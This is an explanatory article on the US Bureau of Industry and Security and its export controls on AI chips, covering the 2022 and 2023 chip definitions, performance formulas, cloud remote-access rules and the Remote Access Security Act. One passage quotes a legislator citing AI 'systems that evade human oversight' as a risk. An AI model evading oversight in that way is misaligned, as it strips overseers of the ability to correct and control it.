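# The Bureau of Industry and Security and the governance of AI computing power in the United States

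## What the Bureau of Industry and Security is and how an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that licenses and polices exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. For most of its history, these were goods such as machine tools, chemicals, sensors and encryption software. Since October 2022, BIS has also written and enforced US limits on selling AI chips abroad. It later took on two tasks closer to AI development: a survey of the companies that train the largest models, and a worldwide licensing system for AI chips and some of the models trained on them. BIS thus became the main US government body dealing with computing power ("compute") as AI policy, although it is an export-control office rather than a technology regulator.

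On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (SI) in US government documents, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The meaning is the same. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the order defines super intelligence by pointing to the existing definition of artificial intelligence in the US Code, and that several agencies still use both terms. A November press release from BIS (2026) concerns "super intelligence (SI) chips and servers", which are the products the industry calls AI chips and servers.

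### From wartime controls to a separate bureau

Congress gave the president power over exports of munitions in 1940 and extended it to civilian goods in 1942. After the war, with Europe and East Asia in ruins, foreign demand for scarce American goods pushed up prices at home, so Congress kept part of that power. The Cold War added a security purpose. The Export Control Act of 1949 allowed restrictions on three grounds: the domestic economy, foreign policy and national security. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021) traces the strategy behind today's system to that act. Also in 1949, the United States and its main European allies founded a committee, COCOM, to coordinate their restrictions on exports to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

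The United States and its allies needed a committee, COCOM, because a ban by one country achieves little when the buyer can get a comparable product from another. Export-control lawyers call this problem foreign availability. American controls were stricter than COCOM's, and by the late 1960s American companies were complaining that they were losing sales to European and Japanese competitors. Congress loosened the American controls in 1969 and again in 1979. COCOM dissolved in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which replaced it, is a looser body whose members cannot block one another's sales.

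Around the end of the Cold War, the George H. W. Bush administration also made more use of what officials call "catch-all" controls. These restrict goods headed for a chemical, biological or missile program, even if the goods are ordinary and not on a list of dangerous items. BIS has since applied the same technique to AI chips.

The bureau is much younger than the controls it administers. Until 1985, dual-use exports were licensed and policed by the International Trade Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that helps American companies sell abroad. The Reagan administration removed those functions to separate export control from export promotion. The Bureau of Export Administration was formally created on October 1, 1987, and the department renamed it the Bureau of Industry and Security in April 2002. Its legal authority was insecure for much of this time because the 1979 statute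 kept lapsing. From 1994 until 2018, apart from one ten-month renewal of the statute, presidents used emergency powers to keep the rules in force. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) then provided a statute with no expiry date, though it has limits that matter for AI.

### Two halves and a double mission

An under secretary heads BIS, and an assistant secretary runs each of its two main parts. Export Administration writes the rules and handles license applications, while Export Enforcement looks for violations. BIS's *Enforcement leadership* page describes a staff of criminal investigators, analysts and compliance specialists who work closely with the licensing officers. One of Export Enforcement's three offices stops American companies from joining foreign boycotts of friendly countries, work that is unrelated to chips. BIS also monitors the health of the American defense industry,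 a secondary role that becomes important with the surveys of AI developers.

Both halves apply the same rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and share a mission of protecting national security and supporting the American economy. In its guiding principles, BIS calls the security of the United States its "paramount concern". It defines security broadly to include the health of the economy and the competitiveness of American industry, and commits itself to avoiding restrictions that hurt American companies abroad without appreciably improving security. BIS summarizes both aims by saying that it "advances national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls."

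The agency's mission statement does not settle how freely American companies should sell AI chips abroad. Supporters of freer sales can argue that foreign revenue pays for the next generation of American chips and keeps the rest of the world building on American technology. Supporters of restrictions can answer that the lead in AI depends on rivals having fewer good chips. Both arguments appeal to technology leadership and security, so in practice whoever directs the agency at the time makes the choice.

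BIS also holds, in its guiding principles, that controls depend on companies understanding the rules and applying them voluntarily. This is largely how the system works, because the exporter carries out most of the steps before any official hears of the sale.

### One shipment of AI chips

Suppose that in December 2026 an American company agrees to sell a few thousand AI chips to a cloud operator in Malaysia. It must first find out whether it needs a license. BIS's *Part 730*, the introductory part of the EAR, defines a dual-use item as one with civil applications as well as military, terrorism or weapons-of-mass-destruction ones. AI chips meet this definition because the same processor can be used to run a chatbot or to do computations for a weapons laboratory. The regulations also cover purely civilian items, but only a relatively small percentage of the exports under them require a license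 application. BIS directs exporters to determine whether they need to apply by examining the facts of the transaction, beginning with what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The seller looks for its product on the Commerce Control List, which covers the goods, software and technology that BIS controls individually. Each entry has an export control classification number (ECCN), a technical description and a reason for control. Advanced AI chips fall under ECCN 3A090, where the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components. Computers that contain such chips have their own entry, 4A090. BIS defends the list's length and detail by arguing that precise technical criteria let companies classify their own goods without depending on an official's judgment. But an entry with precise criteria does not cover products that fall just outside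 them, which is why the performance thresholds BIS chose in 2022 mattered so much to chipmakers.

A seller who is unsure how an item is classified can request an official classification. An item that falls under the EAR but matches no entry is labeled EAR99. BIS says these items usually need no license unless the recipient or the use is restricted.

Whether an item needs a license depends partly on its destination. For most entries, the exporter checks the Country Chart, a table of destinations and reasons for control. According to BIS, an "X" in the relevant box means that the item needs a license for that country. For AI chips, the rules rely heavily on country groups, which are lists of destinations. The A groups contain partners that receive easier terms. The D groups contain countries of concern, listed by type of concern. For instance, D:4 relates to missile technology, and D:5, which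 includes China, relates to American arms embargoes.

Moving a country to another group can remove license requirements for buyers there. In July 2026, a rule in the Federal Register (2026), the U.S. government's official journal, moved the United Arab Emirates from groups D:3 and D:4 to A:5. The Emirati government and approved companies there could then get advanced AI chips without a license.

Controls on Malaysia, by contrast, have tightened. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored license requirements for AI chips going to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. It also added five countries where BIS saw a risk that chips would be diverted: Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The imaginary order therefore needs a license. If the buyer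 were a qualifying subsidiary of an American company, the seller could ship without a license and report the sale.

Even where a license requirement applies, the seller may qualify for a license exception, which allows shipment without an application if the transaction meets published conditions. One such exception, Strategic Trade Authorization, covers certain items going to low-risk destinations. To use it, the exporter must give the foreign buyer the goods' classification numbers and get a statement in which the buyer accepts the terms. This example assumes that no exception fits the Malaysian order.

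**Who will receive it.** The seller checks the buyer against the government's lists of restricted parties. The best known is BIS's Entity List, which names foreign organizations that may not receive controlled US items without a license. A searchable database, the Consolidated Screening List, combines it with other lists from the Departments of Commerce, State and the Treasury. A clean result shows only that the buyer's name is on none of these lists. The search does not cover the buyer's own customers, whose identities matter more than the buyer's when the buyer is a cloud company.

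An end-use control requires a license because of what the buyer will do with an item, regardless of the item's usual treatment or destination. The November rule created one for remote access, which means using chips in a data center over a network without taking possession of them. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center providing "significant" compute to companies that are based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country, or whose ultimate parent is. The American seller would have to ask the Malaysian operator whom it rents to. Because the control depends on what the seller knows at the time of the transaction, much depends on how accurate the operator's answer is.

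The seller could not avoid US export controls by keeping the chips out of the United States. Factories in Taiwan make many of the chips that American companies design, and a shipment could go straight from there to Malaysia. The foreign direct product rule extends US export controls to goods made abroad when they are the direct product of specified American technology or software, or of a plant that depends on it. The version for advanced chips applies to shipments to any destination. Without the rule, BIS would control mainly the chips that pass through the United States.

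The seller applies for a license through BIS's online system. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application alongside BIS, and the government can approve it, refuse it or approve it with conditions. Those conditions can govern how the buyer runs its business. For example, a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register on licenses for certain chips going to China required the recipient to screen its customers rigorously to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips. It also capped total shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume shipped for use in the United States.

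The regulations still apply to the chips once they are in Malaysia. Selling some to a company in another country is a "reexport", and handing them to another Malaysian company is an "in-country transfer". Either may need a new license. Under the November rule, a change of use may also need one, such as when an operator that bought chips for local customers later rents a large share of them to a Chinese company. The company holding the chips at that point is responsible even if it had no part in the original sale.

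BIS can also inspect exported goods in person. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, lists these end-use checks among the duties of Export Enforcement. Officials use them to verify that goods are at the location given in the paperwork and that the recipient is using them as promised. A visit may settle both questions for machine tools, but with AI chips, inspectors can confirm that the servers are in the building and still see little sign of whose work is running on them.

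### Why AI policy came to an export-control agency

To build an AI system, developers need data, algorithms, compute and people who can combine them. Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so anyone who has a copy can make another, and once a copy is out, it is very hard to take back. Chips are physical objects, and this difference is the basis of the general case for compute governance, which means steering AI development by controlling, counting or monitoring access to compute.

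Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) give the fullest version of the argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a data center that uses a great deal of power. Suppliers can exclude a customer by withholding the hardware. Officials can measure computing power, and companies can report it. A few firms dominate key steps in chip production, including design, fabrication and the manufacture of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a government has few companies to deal with.

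Each of these properties suits the export control system that BIS already had, which was built for physical goods. No other input to AI would have fitted it so well. BIS can write a measurable quantity into a control list, and it can require a license for goods that a supplier can withhold. The supply chain has few firms, many of them reliant on American technology, so BIS can use the foreign direct product rule to control items made abroad. BIS could also begin under its existing statute, without waiting for Congress to pass a law about AI.

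However, the first chip rules came out sixteen months before Sastry and colleagues published their paper, so the theory did not bring about the policy. The paper discusses export controls as something governments were already doing. According to Morrison Foerster, the rules since 2022 are meant to limit the compute that Chinese companies can obtain for military and civilian frontier AI. The paper's aims are broader and include public safety and wider access to the benefits of AI.

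Sastry and colleagues also acknowledge weak points in this approach. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and some dangerous specialized models need little compute. Controls give buyers a reason to smuggle and targeted countries a reason to build their own supply. The paper has many authors, from OpenAI, universities and research institutes, and they disagree about which compute policies, if any, would be desirable.

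A government could use control over compute to see who is developing advanced AI, to influence who gets the means to develop it, and to enforce rules on those who do. Export licensing is mostly a tool for the second of these, and it works between countries. It gives the government some information about chips that go abroad, but a developer that buys its chips in the United States and trains its models there does not need an export license for them.

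## How BIS learned to define an AI chip: the rules of October 2022 and October 2023

For years BIS kept American processors out of certain Chinese supercomputers by naming the buyers. In 2015 it put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had built two supercomputers with American parts, and BIS believed the machines served nuclear weapons work. It added more Chinese supercomputer organizations in 2019 and 2021. But Chinese buyers not yet on the list could still order chips, and in October 2022 BIS began to control the chips themselves for the whole country. This required a numerical definition of a chip that matters for AI, and the first definition lasted about a year.

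BIS recounts the earlier cases in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), an interim final rule it released on October 7 of that year. An interim final rule takes effect before BIS collects public comments on it.

### Two limits at once

The new list entry, ECCN 3A090, covered a chip only if it reached both a data transfer limit and a performance limit. Two law-firm guides, ArentFox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) and Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*, give the first as an "aggregate bidirectional transfer rate" of 600 gigabytes per second or more. This rate counts the data a chip can send and receive each second over all its connections except those to volatile memory. The performance limit was 4,800, measured by multiplying the number of operations the chip could perform each second, in trillions, by the bit length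 of the numbers involved.

BIS combined arithmetic speed with link speed because training a large model depends on both. Developers split the work among thousands of chips that constantly exchange partial results, so a chip with fast arithmetic and slow links spends much of its time idle. The score also multiplies arithmetic speed by bit length, since a typical AI chip handles 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This makes the score roughly the same whichever precision the manufacturer advertises.

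BIS's existing performance measure for computers adds up all the processors in a machine, whereas 3A090 applied to a single chip. For very large machines, BIS added an end-use control. Anyone who knew that certain controlled goods would go into a Chinese "supercomputer" needed a license. BIS defined a supercomputer as 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing, or 200 petaflops of 32-bit computing, within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) A year later, BIS asked the public whether ordinary commercial data centers would increasingly meet that definition.

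BIS justified the controls on military and human rights grounds. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its citizens. BIS treated AI mostly as a means to those ends. One commenter objected that Chinese military systems mostly use older chips made in China, which the controls would hardly affect. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which revised the first rule, BIS conceded the point for certain weapons but held that advanced chips are critical for the most advanced weapons and for the supercomputers that help design them.

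### Chipmaking tools and American workers

The 2022 rule also covered what factories need to make chips, because cutting off finished chips would achieve less if Chinese factories could make their own. A second new entry, 3B090, listed eleven kinds of deposition equipment, the machines that lay down thin films of metal and other materials on a chip. One item covers machines that can, at temperatures below 500 °C, fill a structure with tungsten or cobalt without leaving gaps, where the structure is more than five times as deep as it is wide and its opening is under 40 nanometers. BIS also required a license for any item under the EAR, however ordinary, if the seller knew it would help make chips at a Chinese plant that produced advanced ones.

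BIS also restricted how US citizens, permanent residents and companies could help Chinese chip plants. They already needed a license to support foreign weapons programs, but generally only if they knew they were doing so. BIS argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian and defense industry, had made it too hard to know whether work supported a weapons program. Its new rule required a license for helping Chinese plants make the most advanced chips, even if the person or company helping could not tell what the chips were for. The rule applied to services, and to foreign-made equipment that the EAR would not otherwise cover. Commenters warned that foreign companies would stop hiring Americans, and in 2023 BIS responded by exempting clerical work, published information and fundamental research.

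The tool controls fared better than the chip definition, and there is some evidence that they had an effect. In January 2025 Greg Allen of the think tank CSIS interviewed Alan Estevez, the outgoing head of BIS. In the transcript, CSIS's *Reflecting on the Commerce Department's Role in Protecting Critical Technology*, Allen says someone in touch with the supply chain of the Chinese company Huawei told him that deposition and etching equipment was the bottleneck and that only about 20 percent of the AI chips coming off the line were usable. This account is second-hand and two years old.

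### Why BIS dropped the transfer rate

Because the entry covered only chips that reached both limits, a designer could avoid it by slowing the links without changing the processor. Nvidia did this with the A800 and H800, its versions of the A100 and H100 for China. The H800 had the same 16-bit arithmetic as the H100, so it scored more than three times the 4,800 limit but could still be shipped. According to Allen, the Chinese company DeepSeek used H800s to train the model that made the company famous.

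In the 2023 rule, BIS wrote that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to the controlled ones. Estevez was blunter in the CSIS interview: "we had the parameter wrong." The revised 3A090 has no transfer-rate test. Whether a chip is controlled now depends on its processing power, in some cases together with its size.

The document is inconsistent on this point. In one reply to commenters, BIS says it "retains this parameter", perhaps a leftover from an earlier draft, but the transfer rate remains only in 3A991, an entry for lesser chips, at 150 gigabytes per second. Several entries also refer to a "Note 4" of 3A090, which has only three notes. Exporters classify their goods from this text, so such errors can lead them to misclassify.

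### Total processing performance and performance density

The number 4,800 stayed, but BIS defined it properly. A commenter had pointed out that the 2022 rule gave no definition of an "operation" and that the industry had no consistent one. BIS agreed, and built the new measure on the multiply-accumulate, D = A × B + C, the step that AI chips repeat most. The formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

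MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula includes the 2 because manufacturers' datasheets count each multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition. An exporter can therefore multiply the datasheet's operations per second by the bit length. The highest score counts if the chip works at several precisions, and the exporter adds up the scores if it has several processing units.

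Nvidia also advertises higher speeds for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the numbers that are zero. BIS ruled these out, so only the "dense" figure counts. At 16 bits, 4,800 corresponds to 300 trillion operations per second. Nvidia's published figures for its two best-known chips of the period give:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | TPP per mm² |
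|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 |
| H100 (the fastest version) | 989 | 989 × 16 = 15,824 | 814 | 19.4 |

Nvidia's A100, launched in 2020, is only 4 percent over the limit, while the H100 is at more than three times it.

The last column is the measure that BIS added in 2023:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The applicable area is that of the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the computing, in square millimeters. It counts only those made with "non-planar" transistors, the upright kind that advanced factories produce. BIS wanted to stop buyers from getting around a limit on single chips by ordering a larger number of smaller ones. Imagine half an A100, with half the computing power on half the silicon. Its TPP is 2,496, far below 4,800, and two of them would do the work of one A100. But its density is still 6.0, and that brings it under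 control. These are the cut-offs for chips that a company designs or markets for data centers:

| TPP | Performance density | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | 3A090.a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | 3A090.a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | 3A090.b |
| anything lower | | not in 3A090 |

The figure 5.92 is roughly the density of a chip that scores 4,800 on a die of 811 square millimeters, nearly the size of the A100's.

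The A800 and H800 both score above 4,800, so removing the transfer-rate test was enough to catch them. Officials credited the density threshold, according to the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, but this appears to be wrong, because that threshold deals with a different evasion. The threshold also left a gap, since a chip scoring just under 2,400 is outside the entry if its die is larger than 750 square millimeters. Nvidia's next chip for China met those conditions. Neither formula accounts for how fast a chip reads its memory, which matters a great deal when a company runs a finished model for its users.

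Many gaming chips have fast processors but slow links, so without the transfer-rate test, BIS needed another way to exempt them. It excluded chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers, provided they score under 4,800. Unlike the rest of the entry, this exclusion depends on the seller's intentions, and BIS asked for suggestions on how to define it more exactly.

The 2023 rule also covered more of the world. BIS cited reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and running data centers abroad. It extended the license requirement from China and Macau to most countries in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. Everywhere else, the requirement applied to buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A Chinese company could still rent the same chips from a foreign cloud provider, which BIS did not restrict until November 2026.

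### Learning from exporters

Much of the improvement between the two rules came from people outside the agency. Companies advise BIS on products and markets through its technical advisory committees. BIS consulted these committees before October 2022 but put speed first. It argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile chipmaking tools and supercomputer parts. After publishing the 2022 rule, it worked closely with one committee, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, on the definition of TPP. They considered writing a handbook to explain the old calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead.

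BIS received 43 public comments on the 2022 rule and sorted them into 78 topics. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the rule, and another said BIS had been unready to advise on it in the weeks after publication. BIS denied that the rule was too complex but made many of the changes commenters wanted. For example, the 2022 rule had extended the license requirement to anything elsewhere on the control list that matched the performance of the newly controlled chips, and left companies to work out which products those were. The 2023 rule names nine entries and gives each a separate paragraph for such items. BIS received 41 more comments on the revised rule.

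BIS also began to collect information about the trade. In 2022 it expected its new rules as a whole to add about 1,700 license applications a year. In October 2023 it reported that the actual number was lower but did not publish it. The revised rule created a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) for the weaker data-center chips in 3A090.b and for gaming chips scoring 4,800 or more. The seller had to notify BIS before the first shipment to China under a purchase order, and BIS then had 25 days to review the case with other agencies and could refuse. BIS expected 3,000 such notices a year. Many of them covered chips that would have needed no application in 2022, so officials could learn from the notices which products Chinese customers were ordering just below the strictest limit. Exporters also had to cite the nine new paragraphs in their customs filings, which served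 a similar purpose.

Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, may not know how fast a customer's chip will run, and so cannot calculate its TPP. BIS therefore looked for signs that a foundry could check itself. If a customer headquartered in China, another D:5 country or Macau orders a chip with more than 50 billion transistors that will be combined with high-bandwidth memory, the foundry should assume that it may need a license until it has established otherwise. (The A100 has about 54 billion transistors.) For a quick upper estimate of the transistor count, the foundry multiplies the transistor density of its manufacturing process by the area of the die. In close cases, it runs standard design software on the customer's layout file. A later BIS rule, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, gave foundries and chip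 packagers further procedures after the public had asked for them.

### Chips that cannot join a large cluster

At the end of the 2023 rule, BIS asked the public whether engineers could build AI chips that work normally in small groups but cannot join the huge clusters that train the largest models. It offered to exempt such chips from the controls.

BIS sketched a design in which a product could contain up to 256 AI chips with fast connections among themselves, but could exchange no more than 1 gigabyte per second with anything outside in at least one direction. Each chip would prove its membership to the others with a cryptographic signature, using a secret key in tamper-proof hardware. A buyer could train small or medium-sized models on the set, but would find it very hard to join many sets into one large machine. BIS had just removed communication speed from the definition of a controlled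 chip, but under this design a limit on that speed might exempt a product from control. The agency asked how hard the limit would be to circumvent, what it would cost, how long it would take to bring to market and whether anyone would buy the product.

BIS also asked how cloud companies could recognize a customer developing a "large dual-use AI foundation model", perhaps by its number of parameters, its training data or the computing power spent on it, and what rules should then apply. The 2022 rule had been about chips that might help a foreign military, but a year later, after ChatGPT's release, the agency was asking about the models themselves. About two weeks after that, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which led to the agency's survey of AI developers.

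### Whose expertise it was

In the CSIS interview, Estevez said that he had never made a semiconductor and neither had anyone on his team, then immediately corrected himself: "there's probably someone." BIS gained access to that experience partly by luck, because the Commerce Department set up an office to distribute subsidies under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to revive American chip manufacturing, and that office had people who had made chips. Estevez also learned from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Samsung, and from AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these companies had sales at stake, and he acknowledged the complaint that BIS was too close to industry.

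He was a departing official arguing for a bigger budget, so he had some reason to stress how little the agency started with. The 2022 list of deposition tools makes a complete lack of knowledge seem unlikely. Whoever drafted it understood chip manufacturing in detail, whether they worked at BIS, at another agency or in industry.

The aim of the controls came from the White House. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, had argued that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible". BIS described its October 2022 controls as consistent with that policy. Sullivan also helped with the technical details. Estevez recalled a Sunday afternoon on the phone with him and the commerce secretary, going over the details of a parameter. The intelligence agencies supplied part of the case for the 2023 changes.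 There is less evidence that think tanks influenced the controls, and Estevez mentioned none when he listed the people who had taught him about chips.

BIS mostly contributed regulatory skill. It knew how to turn a policy into a control list entry that a company's shipping department could apply, and by 2023 it could write a definition that companies could apply by reading a chip's datasheet. It seems to have depended heavily on others for knowledge of how chips work and what AI developers need from them.

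Some specialization followed inside the agency. Each rule lists an official to whom companies can put technical questions. In 2022 this was the director of the Office of National Security and Technology Transfer Controls, and in 2023 the head of an Information Technology Controls Division. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), BIS's November rule on cloud access, lists the director of an "AI, Computers, and Telecommunications Division", so BIS adopted that name between October 2023 and November 2026. The new name does not show how many chip specialists work there, and BIS has lost expert staff in the meantime.

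## What export-control law lets BIS reach, and what it leaves out

BIS can apply its definition of an AI chip only to transactions that Congress has let it regulate. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers. It applies to foreign companies as well as American ones if the item is under US jurisdiction, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains. That jurisdiction includes foreign-made goods with more than a small ("de minimis") share of American content and goods subject to the foreign direct product rule.

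ECRA also covers some things Americans do without shipping anything. The government can require a license when US citizens, residents or companies anywhere in the world support work on nuclear explosives, missiles, or chemical or biological weapons, or help foreign military intelligence services. BIS used this power in 2022 to restrict Americans' work at Chinese chip plants.

Within these limits, BIS can act unusually fast. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most federal agencies must publish a draft rule and consider public comments before the rule takes effect, and a company can ask a court to strike down a rule it considers unreasonable. ECRA exempts BIS from both the comment process and this type of court review. The Commerce Department cited ECRA when it put its November 2026 rule into force without prior comment, according to Johnson (2026) in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions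 on sale of AI chips abroad*. A company can still bring a constitutional claim or argue that BIS plainly broke a specific and mandatory command in the statute, writes Dong (2026) in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*. In two earlier challenges to the agency's authority, the plaintiffs could not name such a command. A company that thinks BIS has read ECRA too broadly therefore has a poor chance in court, and the agency's reading usually stands.

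### Chips that stay in the United States

ECRA gives BIS almost no power over chips used in the United States, because a domestic sale is not an export and an "in-country transfer" can only happen in a foreign country. The one domestic exception is that showing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, so a chip designer may need a license before some of its engineers can see its designs. The exception does not cover running a program on a finished chip, because doing so reveals none of that technology.

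Foreign companies have also benefited from the gap. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, trains AI models on US-based cloud services from Oracle, according to Dong. If ByteDance wanted the same chips for a data center in China, the seller would need a license.

### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS took a position on remote computing long before companies rented AI chips in large numbers. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS issued an advisory opinion in January 2009 that supplying computing capacity over a network is not subject to the EAR, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014. Under this view, the test is whether a controlled item crosses the border. A cloud customer sends data and receives results, but the machine does not move and its design is not disclosed. BIS reasoned similarly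 about software. A foreigner's use of a program on an American server was not an export as long as the user could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

This distinction matters little to a company that wants to train a model. It needs the chips for a few months, and it keeps the model afterward whether it owned or rented them.

BIS found partial ways around its own opinion. In a May 2025 policy statement, it warned that chip sellers and American companies providing a service might need a license if they knew the computing would train models for weapons programs or military intelligence in China or another arms-embargoed country. It also attached conditions to licenses. Under the January 2026 rule on chips for China, an applicant must give BIS a list of the buyer's intended remote customers in eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, according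 to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Federal Register text shows that the list must also include customers elsewhere whose ultimate parent company is in one of those places. But BIS can attach conditions only to sales that require a license, and at the time most sales to a country such as Malaysia did not.

### The Remote Access Security Act

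Members of Congress from both parties called the cloud exemption a loophole. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, argued in the House that a company that cannot buy a chip should not be able to rent it. The bill he supported, printed in full in the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), would add "remote access" alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers throughout ECRA. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location, if the commerce secretary determines that this use could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

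BIS could then require a license for the rental itself, and punish both the company that provides the access and the customer that uses it. The definition does not depend on where the chip is, so it would also cover Chinese companies renting chips in the United States. It would still not cover American developers, because they are not foreign persons.

Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican who cosponsored the bill, described it more narrowly than it is written. He told the House that it concerned users from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The uses he wanted to prevent included training AI models to enable "systems that evade human oversight". The text the House passed names no countries or particular uses and lets the secretary judge the risk. BIS could therefore use it to restrict foreign access to compute on AI safety grounds, as long as the secretary described the danger as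 one to national security or foreign policy. The secretary would have to keep two congressional committees informed about planned rules but would not need their approval.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 51 to 0, and the full House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. All the votes against came from Republicans, and the bill authorizes no new money for BIS, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *HR 2683 Passes in House* (2026). Senator David McCormick introduced a companion bill in the Senate on December 17, 2025, which went to the Banking Committee, according to WTFVote's *Remote Access Security Act*. The House bill went to the same committee, and the bill tracker PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* page still listed it there in August 2026. Both bills will lapse if Congress does not pass one of them before its term ends in early January 2027.

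### How the November 2026 rule gets at the rental

BIS acted before the Senate did, with a November rule that it says the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote and directed. The rule regulates the sale of the chips, through the end-use control on data centers that supply "significant" compute to Chinese companies, but does not make renting an export. The control applies when the seller has "knowledge" of that use, which under the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot escape it by avoiding questions. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on the cloud without entirely overturning it.

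Under ECRA, putting an item to a new use counts as an in-country transfer, even if the item never moves. An operator that starts renting its chips to a Chinese company can therefore need a license, and BIS did not need a new statute to require one.

Congress had been debating a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and Gabe Amo, a Rhode Island Democrat, told the House that existing law did not explicitly cover it. A company challenging the rule could cite this as a sign that BIS lacked the power. BIS could answer that the rule regulates the transfer of chips, which ECRA plainly covers, and that the agency has long restricted items by end use. BIS has the stronger argument for new sales, and the limits on court review help it further.

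The rule defines significant compute as more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance, the sum of the scores of all the chips involved. An H100 scores 15,824, so the number needed to reach the limit is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A Chinese customer could thus rent 758 H100s, but a 759th would bring the total to 12,010,416 and exceed the limit. The customer could rent about 2,400 of the older A100, which scores 4,992, or about 333 of Nvidia's newer B200, which scores 36,000 on the company's published figures. The number of chips a customer may rent will keep shrinking as chips improve, unless BIS raises the limit.

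These numbers are small by the standards of AI training. DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model it released in December 2024. At the H100's score, those chips total about 32 million, or 2.7 times the limit. The limit is also much lower than the national quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. For countries that had quotas, they started at 790 million, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

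However, the threshold measures computing speed, regardless of how long the customer uses the chips. A customer that rents 750 H100s for a year gets about as much computation as one that rents 3,000 for three months, but only the larger rental exceeds the limit. A customer willing to wait could therefore train a sizable model without the operator needing a license, although taking a year is a serious disadvantage in AI.

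A customer might also spread the work over several sites, so BIS adds up the compute across "linked data centers", meaning facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Separate sites run by unrelated companies would seem to fall outside this definition. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS might count them together, and to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest. BIS's introduction to the rule refers both to compute for "an entity" and to compute for "companies", so an operator with ten Chinese customers that each rent 100 H100s may not know whether to count them separately or together.

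The rule covers AI chips, computers containing them, and the related software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold separately. The usual de minimis allowance for foreign-made goods with little American content does not apply, so a foreign manufacturer that builds American AI chips into its own servers cannot rely on it if the manufacturer knows the servers are going to a data center of this kind.

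BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the programs that online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their users, because it considers them less of a security threat. The exemption will be hard to police. ByteDance, for example, recommends videos and also trains general AI models, and the same chips can do both. A data center operator would have to know who its customer was and what the customer was computing.

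BIS has a weaker legal case against data centers that were already serving Chinese companies. If an operator bought its chips before November 2026 and has not changed what it does with them, there may be no new export, reexport or transfer for BIS to regulate. Such operators have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which would affect their next shipment of chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions in the same rule about the legal status of these earlier arrangements "significant but contestable". An operator could reply that BIS had advised since 2009 that renting out computing was outside its rules.

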